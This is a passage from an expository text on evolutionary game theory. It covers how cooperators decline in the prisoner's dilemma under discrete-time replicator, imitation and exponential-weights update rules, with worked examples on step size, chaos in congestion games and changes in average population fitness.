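q(x) = [(1 − x)(F0 + S) + x(F0 + R)] / [(1 − x)(F0 + P) + x(F0 + T)]

When cooperators are very rare, q is close to (F0 + S)/(F0 + P), and when they are very common, q is close to (F0 + R)/(F0 + T). Both values are below 1 in a prisoner's dilemma because S < P and R < T.

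Call the larger of these two values q_max. Then

F0 + S ≤ q_max × (F0 + P)

F0 + R ≤ q_max × (F0 + T)

If we multiply the first line by 1 − x and the second by x, then add them, we get f_C ≤ q_max × f_D. So q is at most q_max, whatever the share of cooperators. After n generations the odds are at most the starting odds times q_max to the power n, which tends to zero because q_max is below 1. The share of cooperators is always smaller than the odds, so it tends to zero too.

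Reversing the inequalities in the same steps shows that q is never below q_min, the smaller of the two end values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haystack PDs Become Stag Hunts* uses this kind of bound for a population with no baseline. In that population, the number of defectors per cooperator grows in each generation by a factor of at least T/R or P/S, whichever is smaller.

The proof assumes that the payoffs and the baseline stay the same. Suppose instead that the baseline in the running example starts at 1 and doubles every generation, so that the game matters less and less. Starting from x = 0.5, the share of cooperators still falls every generation, but it levels off at about 21 per cent. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, gives a general condition for a baseline that grows without limit. Dominated strategies still disappear if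 the reciprocals of the baselines add up to infinity. Cooperators would therefore vanish if the baseline grew by 1 each generation, because the reciprocals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on have no finite sum, while those of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on add up to only 2.

### Whether the decline speeds up or slows down

As x rises from 0 to 1, q moves steadily from one end value to the other without turning back. Its direction depends on the sign of

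(R − S)(F0 + P) − (T − P)(F0 + S)

In the running example this is 3 − F0. If the baseline is below 3, q is smallest when cooperators are rare, so the odds shrink faster as cooperators decline. If the baseline is above 3, the shrinking slows down instead. At exactly 3, cooperators have a fitness of 3 + 3x and defectors 4 + 4x, so q is 0.75 at every x.

The switch happens because losing cooperators has two effects. The fitness gap, 1 + x, shrinks, which slows the decline. But defectors' fitness also falls, because they have fewer cooperators to exploit, and this speeds the decline by making a given gap larger relative to their fitness. With a large baseline, defectors' fitness hardly changes, so the first effect is stronger. In the donation game the gap is always c, so only the second effect remains, and the odds always shrink faster as cooperators get rarer.

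### Counting generations

To find how long a decline takes, divide the logarithm of the total fall in the odds by the logarithm of the fall per generation. Going from 99 per cent cooperators to 1 per cent takes the odds from 99 to 1/99, a fall by a factor of 9,801. If q were constant, the number of generations would be

n = ln(9,801) / ln(1/q)

rounded up to a whole number. Putting in q_min gives the shortest possible time, and q_max gives the longest.

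With the running payoffs and F0 = 1, q lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The formula gives 13.3 generations for q = 1/2 and 22.7 for q = 2/3, so the decline takes between 14 and 23 generations. Applying the update rule step by step shows that it takes exactly 19.

| Generation | Share of cooperators, with F0 = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.928 |
| 10 | 0.610 |
| 11 | 0.499 |
| 15 | 0.112 |
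| 18 | 0.019 |
| 19 | 0.0095 |

The share of cooperators drops by only half a percentage point in the first generation, and they are still in the majority after ten. But the odds fall by a third in that first generation, from 99 to about 66. The share hardly moves at first because there are so few defectors that even fast growth leaves them a small minority. The odds, or their logarithm, are therefore a better guide than the share to how strongly selection is acting.

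The baseline makes a large difference to these times:

| F0 | q when cooperators are rare | q when they are common | Bounds on generations from 99% to 1% | Exact number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | at most 18 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 14 to 23 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 60 to 88 | 72 |

The bounds are tight only when the two end values of q are close together. They are still useful when the share of cooperators is known only roughly, because they depend only on the four payoffs and the baseline.

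### Faster and slower than geometric

In the first row of the table, q is zero when cooperators are rare, so the odds do not settle down to shrinking by a fixed factor. With S = F0 = 0, the fitness-proportional rule becomes

x' = x × xR / (average fitness)

When cooperators are rare, nearly everyone is a defector meeting other defectors, so average fitness is close to P and

x' ≈ (R/P)x²

The square appears because a cooperator now leaves offspring only if it meets another cooperator. If cooperators become ten times rarer, each one is also ten times less likely to meet another, so the next generation has a hundred times fewer cooperators.

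In the running example, the rule is x' ≈ 3x². The earlier calculation, which started from an even split, gave a cooperator share of 0.0003 after five generations. The share falls to 1 in 4 million after six generations and 1 in 6 trillion after seven. The equation never gives exactly zero, but a real population would have run out of cooperators by then.

The same thing happens whenever F0 + S = 0, even if neither term is zero. The multiplier is then (F0 + R)/(F0 + P). For example, with Brown and Taddei's payoffs, the smallest baseline that keeps fitness from going negative is 0.5. Since R = 1 and P = 0, the multiplier is 1.5/0.5, which is again 3. A modeller who picks the smallest such baseline therefore also picks an extremely abrupt ending, perhaps without meaning to.

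At the other extreme, the decline can be slower than geometric when P = S, meaning that a cooperator and a defector do equally well against a defector. This is no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma, and q approaches 1 as cooperators become rare, so the proof above doesn't apply. Cooperators still decline because they do worse than defectors against cooperators, but meetings with cooperators become rarer.

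Counting defectors per cooperator shows how slow this is. In one generation that number rises by

(1 − x)(T − R) / f_C

When cooperators are rare, this is close to (T − R)/(F0 + P). Defectors per cooperator therefore rise by a fixed amount each generation instead of by a fixed factor. After many generations,

x ≈ (F0 + P) / [(T − R)n]

Raising S from 0 to 1 in the running example, with F0 = 1, gives x ≈ 1/n. From an even split, cooperators take 108 generations to fall to 1 per cent, compared with 8 when S = 0. Falling from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about 900 more generations, compared with 4 when S = 0. Even a little mutation or migration could outweigh selection this weak.

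The formula applies only when F0 + P is positive. If P = S and F0 + P = 0, meetings with defectors yield no offspring for either type, so q equals (F0 + R)/(F0 + T) at every x and the decline is exactly geometric.

A similar delay occurs at the start if T = R, because a defector then gains nothing from meeting a cooperator. While defectors are rare, the number of cooperators per defector falls by about (P − S)/(F0 + R) each generation. If T in the running example is 3 instead of 5, F0 is 1, and there is initially one defector for every thousand cooperators, defectors need about 4,000 generations to reach half the population, compared with 17 when T is 5.

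### Reversing one inequality at a time

The two end values of q also show the effect of each payoff inequality. When defectors are rare, almost everyone meets cooperators, so only R and T matter. When cooperators are rare, only S and P matter. Reversing one inequality therefore changes what happens at only one end.

| | P > S | S > P |
|---|---|---|
| **T > R** | Cooperators vanish | Both types persist |
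| **R > T** | Either type can take over, depending on the start | Defectors vanish |

Consider first S > P, with T > R as before. Rare cooperators now have higher fitness than the defectors around them, and rare defectors still have higher fitness than the cooperators around them. Each type grows when it is rare, so neither disappears. The fitnesses are equal at

x* = (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]

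Raising S to 2 in the running example puts this balance at one third. The baseline does not affect its position, because it cancels out of the fitness gap.

A population with discrete generations might be expected to jump back and forth across x*, but under the fitness-proportional rule it can't. If o stands for the odds, the rule is

o' = o × [(F0 + S) + (F0 + R)o] / [(F0 + P) + (F0 + T)o]

When all four fitnesses are positive, the derivative of the right-hand side is positive for every positive o. So if one population has lower odds than another, it also has lower odds in the next generation. Since a population at x* stays there, one that starts below x* rises towards it without passing it, and one that starts above x* falls towards it. This is why the biological rule settles down in the two-option congestion games that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied, however long the generations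 are.

The hawk–dove game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of this kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two animals compete for a prize worth V. Doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. If hawks are the defectors, then T = V, R = V/2, P = (V − C)/2 and S = 0. With V = 4 and C = 2, these payoffs are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and doves die out. If C rises to 8, P falls to −2, below S. Doves then settle at half the population, because a rare dove avoids the fights that hawks have with each other.

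Now suppose R > T, with P > S as before. Each type now does better when it is common. Rare defectors die out among cooperators, and rare cooperators die out among defectors. The fitnesses are equal at

x* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

but this time the population moves away from x*. Below it, cooperators vanish, and above it, defectors do. In the earlier example with T lowered to 2, the dividing line is at one half. With F0 = 1, a population close to that line moves about 20 per cent further from it each generation, so one that starts at 51 per cent cooperators ends with no defectors, and one that starts at 49 per cent ends with no cooperators. Theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

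Reversing both inequalities simply exchanges the roles of the two types, and cooperators take over from any mixed start.

Defectors can invade a population of cooperators because T > R, and cooperators cannot invade a population of defectors because P > S. King (2019), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, reaches the same conclusion for a population with no baseline by calculating the slope of the update rule where everyone cooperates and where everyone defects. Each generation, the share of a few defectors among cooperators is multiplied by T/R, and the share of a few cooperators among defectors is multiplied by S/P, which is less than 1.

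These calculations cover only populations that are nearly all one type. They are enough to show what happens in between because the fitness gap is a straight line in x, so if it is positive at both ends, it must be positive everywhere between them. When individuals interact in larger groups, the gap can be a curve, and some mixtures might then favour cooperators even though defectors do better at both ends.

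Hofbauer and Sigmund give the same list of outcomes for the continuous equation with two types, apart from the trivial case in which the types always do equally well and nothing changes. Part of this generalises to any number of types. Akin (1980), in *Domination or Equilibrium*, showed that if no equilibrium contains every type, there must be domination among them. The prisoner's dilemma has no equilibrium containing both types, since the fitness gap is never zero.

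### Dominated strategies in general

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case of the broader question of whether selection always eliminates strictly dominated strategies. Under the continuous replicator equation, it does. Viossat credits this result to Akin and gives a short proof, which for two types uses the logarithm of the odds. This logarithm changes at a rate of f_C − f_D, which is −(1 + x) in the running example. It therefore falls by at least 1 per unit of time, so the odds tend to zero.

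Other continuous rules have the same effect. Nachbar (1990), in *"Evolutionary" Selection Dynamics in Games*, studied a class of selection dynamics that includes the replicator equation and found that they all converge in games that players could solve by repeatedly removing dominated strategies. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, and removing cooperation solves it in a single step.

Discrete generations are different. Taking logarithms of the odds rule gives

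ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln f_C − ln f_D

The proof now has to compare the logarithms of the fitnesses instead of the fitnesses themselves. This works when one strategy dominates another directly, since the larger number also has the larger logarithm. But a strategy can also be dominated by a mixture, meaning that choosing at random between two other strategies would do better on average, whatever the opponent does. Averages of logarithms don't always have the same order as averages of the original numbers.

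Suppose, for example, that wet and dry years alternate and each generation lasts a year. The first type leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, the second leaves 1 in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, and the third leaves 2.2 every year. An even mixture of the first two would average 2.5 offspring every year, so it strictly dominates the third type. But over two years the first and second types each multiply by 4 × 1 = 4, while the third multiplies by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84, so the third type takes over even though it is dominated. Viossat uses the same idea in his counterexamples, but with an opponent who switches between two moves instead of changing weather.

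A larger baseline removes the paradox. If every type has 10 more offspring each year, the first two multiply by 14 × 11 = 154 over two years and the third by 12.2 × 12.2, or about 149, so the third type now dies out. This happens whenever the baseline is above 1.4. Viossat proves that for any game and any dominated strategy in it, the discrete rule eliminates the strategy if the baseline is large enough. This fits with the discrete rule getting closer to the continuous equation as the baseline rises.

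In that example the changes came from the weather, but a population can also generate them itself. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) added a fourth strategy to a version of rock–scissors–paper, one that is never the best to play, whatever the population's mix. Without it, the other three rise and fall in turn in widening cycles, so that at most times one or two of them make up nearly the whole population. The strategy that would then do best is rare, so it adds little to the average fitness. The fourth strategy does worse than the best but better than the average, so it spreads whenever it becomes scarce. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that it dies out only if the other three start in exactly equal shares.

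They also showed that such strategies do disappear if individuals can inherit mixed strategies. The fourth strategy survives because no individual plays the mixture that dominates it, so there are no offspring playing that mixture who could replace those playing the fourth strategy.

In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) identified a condition, called convex monotonicity, that is sufficient and essentially necessary for selection to eliminate all strictly dominated pure strategies. Under this condition, if a mixture of strategies earns more than a single strategy, the strategies in the mixture also have a higher average growth rate. The continuous replicator equation meets this condition, but the discrete rule can fail it because a strategy whose fitness varies grows more slowly over time than one with the same average fitness and no variation.

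None of this lets cooperators survive in the two-type prisoner's dilemma, because defection dominates cooperation on its own. In every generation, a defector has more offspring than a cooperator, so cooperators never regain the share they have lost.

Cooperators still vanish when the population includes other types, as long as defectors do better than cooperators against every type of partner. The proof uses the ratio of cooperators to defectors, which shrinks by at least a fixed factor each generation however the other types rise and fall. Defectors might not take over, since a third type could replace them too. The proof no longer applies if a third type helps cooperators and harms defectors, because defectors then don't do better against every type.

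The proof also requires the fitter type to always have the higher per-capita growth rate. This holds when strategies are inherited, but *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that if individuals copy others in a way that favours rare types, a dominated strategy can survive even when there are only two strategies.

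## Choosing among discrete-time update rules

Under the fitness-proportional rule, a strategy's share changes according to how many offspring its players leave. When people copy each other or learn from experience, shares change in other ways and may need other rules. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three rules: reproduction, pairwise proportional imitation and exponential weights. All three approach the continuous replicator equation as the step length δ shrinks. As before, u_C and u_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors per unit of time, and u_D − u_C is 1 + x in the running example. When δ is small, the choice of rule hardly matters, but when δ is large, the rules can give different speeds of change and, in some games, different long-run outcomes.

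### The three rules

The reproduction rule is the fitness-proportional rule with a step of adjustable length:

x' = x(1 + δu_C) / (1 + δ × average u)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by δ shows again that the step acts as a baseline of 1/δ, so a longer step means a smaller baseline. If no payoff is negative, δ can be as large as we like. In Brown and Taddei's example, which needs a baseline of at least 0.5, δ can be at most 2.

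In pairwise proportional imitation, nobody is born or dies. Each individual occasionally compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population. If the other earns more, the individual switches to the other's type with a probability proportional to the difference. If not, it stays as it is. In the prisoner's dilemma only cooperators ever switch. A cooperator observes a defector with probability 1 − x and then sees a payoff difference of u_D − u_C, so

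x' = x − δx(1 − x)(u_D − u_C)

In the running example this becomes x' = x − δx(1 − x²). With δ = 1 it is simply x' = x³.

The exponential-weights rule comes from the theory of learning. A learner keeps a running total of what each strategy has earned and chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. In a population, the shares take the place of the probabilities. Each step adds δu to a strategy's total and so multiplies its weight by e^(δu):

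x' = x e^(δu_C) / [x e^(δu_C) + (1 − x) e^(δu_D)]

Each step multiplies the odds of cooperation by e^(−δ(u_D − u_C)). This is the same formula as for reproduction with the exponential fitness function, with δ as the strength of selection, so a shared baseline again has no effect.

Suppose half the population cooperates and δ = 1. Cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3. Under reproduction, the share of cooperators falls to 0.385, as in the earlier calculation with F0 = 1. Under imitation, cooperators observe defectors half the time and the payoff difference is 1.5, so three quarters of the cooperators switch and their share falls to 0.125. Under exponential weights, the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^(−1.5), or 0.223, and the share of cooperators falls to 0.182.

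| | 1 step, δ = 1 | 2 steps, δ = 1 | 3 steps, δ = 1 | 10 steps, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 0.385 | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.238 |
| Imitation | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.000000007 | 0.201 |
| Exponential weights | 0.182 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.206 |
| Continuous equation | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.208 |

The first and last columns cover the same amount of time. After ten short steps, all three rules give results fairly close to those of the continuous equation, but after one long step their results differ widely. After two long steps, the reproduction rule leaves about 140 times as many cooperators as the imitation rule.

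Reproduction is the slowest because its one-step change in the share equals imitation's change divided by 1 + δ × average u. At x = 0.5 the average payoff is 2.25, so imitation's fall of 0.375 becomes a fall of 0.375/3.25, or 0.115.

The collapse under imitation is partly due to the choice of δ = 1. When cooperators are rare, nearly everyone they observe is a defector earning about 1 more than they do, so nearly all of them switch when δ = 1. With δ = 0.9, a tenth of them would remain cooperators at each update, and the decline would eventually become geometric.

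### When a step is too long for imitation

If δ is greater than 1 in the running example, the imitation rule can produce a negative share of cooperators. With δ = 1.5 and x = 0.3, a cooperator has a 0.7 chance of observing a defector, who earns 1.3 more. The fraction of cooperators who switch is then 1.5 × 0.7 × 1.3 = 1.365, which is greater than 1. The new share is 0.3 × (1 − 1.365), or about −0.11.

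The error may not show up at once. With the same δ, a population that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.64 and then 0.08, which both look reasonable, before it reaches −0.04. Checking only the final value can also miss the error. From −0.11 the formula gives 0.05, then −0.03, and the values keep alternating in sign as they shrink towards zero, which is the right answer. With δ = 2.2 the formula settles into a cycle between 0.30 and −0.30, which is an artefact of the step.

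The limit on δ is stricter if the process is taken literally, with each individual observing one other per step. The probability of switching after seeing a defector is then δ(1 + x), which cannot exceed 1, so δ must be at most one half for the rule to work at every x. Even if every cooperator who saw a defector switched, a fraction x of the cooperators would have seen another cooperator and stayed, leaving a share of x². At δ = 1 the rule gives x³, which is lower and so requires more than one observation per step. In any prisoner's dilemma, a step size δ of no more than 1 divided by the larger of T − R and P − S is safe whether or not the process is taken literally.

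Exponential weights keep the shares between 0 and 1 for any payoffs and any step length, because exponentials are always positive.

### Overshooting in a congestion game

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos tested the rules on a congestion game with two actions, A and B. A player gets 0 if it chooses the same action as its partner, γ_A if it plays A against B, and γ_B if it plays B against A. Each action's payoff therefore falls as more players choose it, and the two payoffs are equal when a share p = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B) of the population plays A. Under the continuous equation, the share playing A converges to p from any mixed population.

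They proved that the reproduction rule also takes every mixed population to p, whatever the step. The other two rules do so only if the step is short enough:

- Under imitation, the outcome depends on p. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, the population still converges for every step that keeps the shares valid. Between those values, long steps make p unstable, so that almost no starting point leads there. If p is between about 0.444 and 0.556, the longest valid steps produce chaos.
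- Under exponential weights, every p becomes unstable when the step is long enough. If γ_A and γ_B differ, still longer steps lead to chaos. If they are equal, nearly every population ends up alternating between two shares.

Chaos here is meant in the sense defined by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. There is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. A small error in measuring the starting share can then make a long-range forecast badly wrong, even though the rule involves no chance.

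For example, suppose δ is 1, γ_A and γ_B are both 5 (so p is one half), and 60 per cent of the population starts out playing A.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 0.529 | 0.508 | 0.502 | 0.5 |
| Imitation | 0.360 | 0.683 | 0.287 | alternates between 0.276 and 0.724 |
| Exponential weights | 0.356 | 0.700 | 0.240 | alternates between 0.145 and 0.855 |

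At the start, B has a slightly higher payoff than A, 3 versus 2. Under imitation and exponential weights, so many players switch to B that it becomes crowded, and in the next step even more switch back to A.

Reproduction avoids this because relative payoffs limit how far it can move the population in one step. With a very long step, its baseline is close to zero and the odds change by a factor of u_A/u_B, which is 2/3 here. This takes the starting odds of 1.5 to 1, which is exactly the balance. The same cancellation happens from any mixed start in this congestion game, so the population reaches p in one generation unless a baseline makes it stop short.

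Rules based on copying can cause problems in other games of this kind too. In *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) studied all two-action games in which each action does better when it is rare. For each game, they constructed a slightly altered version of pairwise proportional imitation that becomes chaotic when the steps are long enough.

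The snowdrift game belongs to this class. Raising S to 2 in the running example creates a balance at one third cooperators. The population settles there under the reproduction rule and, at every valid step, under pairwise proportional imitation, although one third is at the edge of the range in which imitation could fail to settle. Under exponential weights, the population no longer settles there once δ is above 3. So if S might exceed P, the choice of rule can affect the predicted long-run outcome as well as its timing.

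### Why the prisoner's dilemma cannot cycle

In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors earn more than cooperators at every x, so there is no mixed equilibrium to overshoot. Under all three rules, the share of cooperators falls at every valid step. The population therefore cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier share would require the share to rise at some point.

The cooperators' share also cannot stop falling partway. Because it keeps falling but never drops below zero, it must approach a limit, and that limit must be a rest point, a share that the rule leaves unchanged. The only rest points are 0 and 1, and a falling share cannot approach 1, so the limit is 0. For reproduction, the bound on the odds proved earlier gives the same result. For exponential weights, the payoff gap in the running example is always at least 1, so each step multiplies the odds by at most e^(−δ), which also drives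 the share to 0.

In *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics*, Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2017) analyzed the imitation rule across the different kinds of two-strategy game. For prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs that keep the shares valid, they found that every mixed population goes to all defectors, without cycles or chaos. The same rule did produce cycles and chaos in two other games, Leader and Battle of the Sexes.

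### Overshooting with three strategies

Reproduction can overshoot as well if there are more than two types. Taylor and Jonker showed this with a form of rock–paper–scissors in which each strategy earns 1 against one of the others, −1 against the third, and −ε against itself, where ε is a small positive number. Because each strategy loses slightly against itself, a strategy that becomes common is at a disadvantage, and the equal mixture is an ESS.

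With ε = 0.1 and Taylor and Jonker's baseline of 1, the fitnesses are 2 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.9 for a tie. A population close to the equal mixture circles around it and moves about 14 per cent further away each generation, because the best response has changed by the time the population has responded to the current shares.

Hofbauer's *Game Dynamics* gives a test for games of this form. In continuous time, the equal mixture is stable if the payoff for a tie is below the average of the payoffs for a win and a loss. In discrete generations, the fitness for a tie must be below the geometric mean of the fitnesses for a win and a loss, which is the square root of their product. Here the tie value of 0.9 meets the continuous-time condition, because the average of 2 and 0 is 1, but not the discrete-time condition, because their geometric mean is 0.

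A larger baseline brings the arithmetic and geometric means closer together. With F0 = 6 the fitnesses are 7, 5 and 5.9, and the mixture is stable because the geometric mean of 7 and 5, about 5.92, is slightly above 5.9. The mixture becomes stable once the baseline exceeds 5.05, which corresponds to a step of about 0.2 in the reproduction rule. The equal mixture is an ESS at every baseline, even below that threshold.

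### What speaks for each rule

For organisms that breed once and die, the reproduction rule is the best justified, because it follows from counting each type's offspring. It requires an estimate of how much of an organism's reproduction doesn't depend on the game, but that is a real property a biologist could try to measure.

Pandit and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that reproduction is the better model in general. They point out that it fails in prisoner's dilemmas with a negative payoff, while imitation often still works. This is true of the version without a baseline, but they also show that adding a baseline, which they interpret as fitness without any interaction, widens the range of games the rule can handle. They also call it artificial that a given payoff advantage matters less when average fitness is high. But this effect is natural for offspring counts, because one extra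 offspring changes population shares less when everyone else has ten than when everyone else has two.

Where payoffs are profits or points, that objection is stronger, and imitation may fit better. It suits people or firms that can see how others are doing and copy them. It depends only on payoff differences, so it can handle negative payoffs. Hofbauer interprets the step as the probability of having an opportunity to switch between rounds, which a modeller can try to estimate. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) still uses the imitation interpretation, justifying its continuous replicator equation by having agents copy those with higher payoffs at a rate proportional to the difference. A discrete simulation of that process would need the imitation rule, with a short enough step.

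Exponential weights suit learners who track the past performance of each strategy without knowing the rules of the game. They are also robust in software, because every payoff table produces valid shares. However, only the shares themselves limit the size of a step, so the rule overshoots badly in congestion games.

Pandit and colleagues also argue for imitation on the grounds that if a real system behaves irregularly, its model should be able to produce chaos. Irregular data are weak evidence for a rule, because changing weather, small samples and measurement errors also produce them. The argument does not help choose a rule for a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, where none of the three rules can produce irregular behaviour.

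Under any of the rules, the effect of the step δ depends on the units of payoff, so doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling δ. A report of a simulation with δ = 1 therefore has to include the payoffs, and anyone who rescales the payoffs has to rescale δ by the inverse factor.

### Names and numbers

Authors number these rules differently, and two of the labels are nearly reversed.

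| Rule | Falniowski and Mertikopoulos | Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Model I | Type II, without a separate baseline |
| Imitation | Model II | Type I, with δ = 1 |
| Exponential weights | Model III | – |

A rule's name doesn't reliably identify its formula either. Computer scientists use "multiplicative weights" for the exponential rule, but the reproduction rule is the same as an algorithm called "linear multiplicative weights". *Shift maps and statistical invariants for some dynamical systems* (2026) uses "replicator map" for a formula that behaves like exponential weights, although many biologists would take the term to mean the reproduction rule.

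The quickest way to identify a rule is to apply it once to the running example, from x = 0.5 with δ = 1, and compare the result with the one-step shares in this section's first table. A result of 0.333, which is not in the table, means that the rule models reproduction with no baseline.

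## Following average fitness as defection spreads

As the share of cooperators falls towards zero, the average payoff moves towards P, which is less than a population of all cooperators would earn. In some prisoner's dilemmas the average falls steadily, in others it rises at first, and in others it drops below P and then recovers.

### The average-payoff formula

Let W(x) be the average payoff when a share x of the population cooperates. Weighting each type's expected payoff by its share gives

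W(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P

Each term corresponds to one kind of pair. Two cooperators meet in a share x² of pairs and earn R each. Two defectors meet in a share (1 − x)² and earn P each. The remaining pairs are mixed, and their members earn T + S between them. Collecting powers of x gives

W(x) = P + x(T + S − 2P) + x²(R − T − S + P)

The average payoff W(x) equals R when everyone cooperates and P when everyone defects. Average fitness is F0 + W(x), so the baseline F0 raises the whole curve without changing its shape.

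The slope of W is a straight line in x, so checking its sign at the two ends is enough. It is 2R − (T + S) at x = 1 and (T + S) − 2P at x = 0. The average therefore falls throughout the cooperators' decline only if

2R ≥ T + S ≥ 2P

While defectors are rare, an extra defector usually turns a pair of cooperators into a mixed pair, changing the pair's total from 2R to T + S. Once cooperators are rare, an extra defector usually turns a mixed pair into a pair of defectors, changing the total from T + S to 2P. The left-hand inequality is almost the same as the condition 2R > T + S that some authors require for repeated play. At least one of the two inequalities always holds because R > P.

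The table gives the average payoff in three prisoner's dilemmas.

| Share of cooperators, x | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 8, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.5, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.69 | 3.25 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.38 |
| 0.333 | 1.89 | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 2.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the running example, W(x) = 1 + 3x − x², and the average falls continuously from 3 to 1 as defection spreads. The average payoff in the donation game, (b − c)x, also falls continuously because it is proportional to the share of cooperators.

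With T = 8, the average payoff is W(x) = 1 + 6x − 4x². A mixed pair earns 8 in total and two cooperators earn only 6, so the first defectors raise the average. It peaks at 3.25 when three quarters of the population cooperates and falls back to 3, its all-cooperator value, when half does. If the population starts with 90 per cent cooperators and F0 = 1, the average payoff in successive generations is 3.16, 3.24, 3.20 and 2.88, so measurements of only the first two would show it rising as defectors spread.

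With T = 4 and P = 2.5, W(x) = 2.5 − x + 1.5x². Mixed pairs now do worst, earning 4 in total compared with 5 for two defectors and 6 for two cooperators. Average fitness falls to 2.33 when a third of the population still cooperates, then rises back to 2.5 because mixed pairs disappear along with the remaining cooperators.

### Why selection can lower the average

Because defectors have higher fitness than cooperators, replacing cooperators with defectors would raise average fitness if each type's fitness stayed the same. In the running example with F0 = 0 and x = 0.5, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3, for an average of 2.25. After one generation, a third of the population cooperates. If the two fitnesses hadn't changed, the new average would be 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.5.

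But each type's fitness depends on how common cooperators are. With fewer cooperators to meet, cooperators' fitness drops to 1 and defectors' to 2.33, so the average falls to 1.89. The change in the mix adds 0.25 to the average, and the drop in both fitnesses subtracts 0.61.

The slope of W shows what selection leaves out. It can be written as

(f_C − f_D) + [x(R − S) + (1 − x)(T − P)]

The difference f_C − f_D is what an individual gains or loses by being a cooperator. The part in square brackets is what its partner gains by meeting a cooperator instead of a defector. Both affect average fitness, but only f_C − f_D determines which type spreads. In the running example at x = 0.5, being a cooperator lowers an individual's fitness by 1.5 and raises its partner's by 3.5.

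Average fitness can also fall when both types survive. In the earlier snowdrift game with S = 2, the average payoff at the balance of one third cooperators is 2.33, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. In *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, Svensson and Connallon (2018) credit the geneticist Sewall Wright with first noticing that selection can reduce a population's fitness when each type's fitness depends on how common it is.

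How often a spreading mutant lowers average fitness depends on which new types appear. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* (Huang, Werner and Traulsen, 2012) models a population of one type into which a mutant arrives with randomly drawn payoffs. Let θ be the probability that any one of the new payoffs is higher than what the original type earns against itself. If the mutant dominates the original type, it lowers average fitness with probability (1 − θ)², which is 81 per cent when θ is 0.1.

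When θ is below about 0.29, a new mutant is more likely to lower average fitness than to raise it, counting mutants that die out. These figures depend on the new payoffs being independent of each other. But a mutant that does well against one type may also tend to do well against the other, and Huang and colleagues expect such correlations to make declines less common.

### Games with symmetric payoffs

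Selection does raise average fitness in games where both players in a pair always receive the same payoff, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call partnership games. With two types, this makes the payoff table symmetric, so T = S. A prisoner's dilemma can't be a partnership game because T is greater than S.

In a symmetric game, whatever an individual gains from its type, its partner gains too. The slope of W is then exactly 2(f_C − f_D), so the spread of the fitter type raises average fitness. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that average payoff increases under the discrete rule in every such game, and that the population always settles. The standard equation for selection on a single gene has this form, with alleles (versions of the gene) as the players. Two alleles in the same organism share its chance of survival.

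*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) splits any payoff table into a symmetric part and a remainder, and shows that the average depends only on the symmetric part. In the running example, the symmetric part replaces both T and S with their mean, 2.5. The average at every x stays the same, but cooperators now earn more than defectors against either type, with 3 versus 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 versus 1 against a defector. From x = 0.5 with F0 = 0, the cooperators' share would rise to 0.61 in one generation, and the average would rise from 2.25 to 2.46.

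Transferring 2.5 from the cooperator's payoff to the defector's in every mixed pair turns this game back into the prisoner's dilemma. The transfer leaves average fitness unchanged at any given mix of the two types, but it makes defectors fitter than cooperators, so the population moves down the same curve instead of up.

Even in a symmetric game, selection may not lead to the highest average fitness. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and the members of a mixed pair earn nothing. If a fifth of the population cooperates at first, defectors take over. The average rises from 0.76 to 1, but a population of all cooperators would average 3.

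### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many biologists took it to mean that selection always raises a population's average fitness, at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to that reading. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher meant the theorem to cover only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection, with each type's fitness held fixed.

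In a population with discrete generations and two types that breed true, this part is

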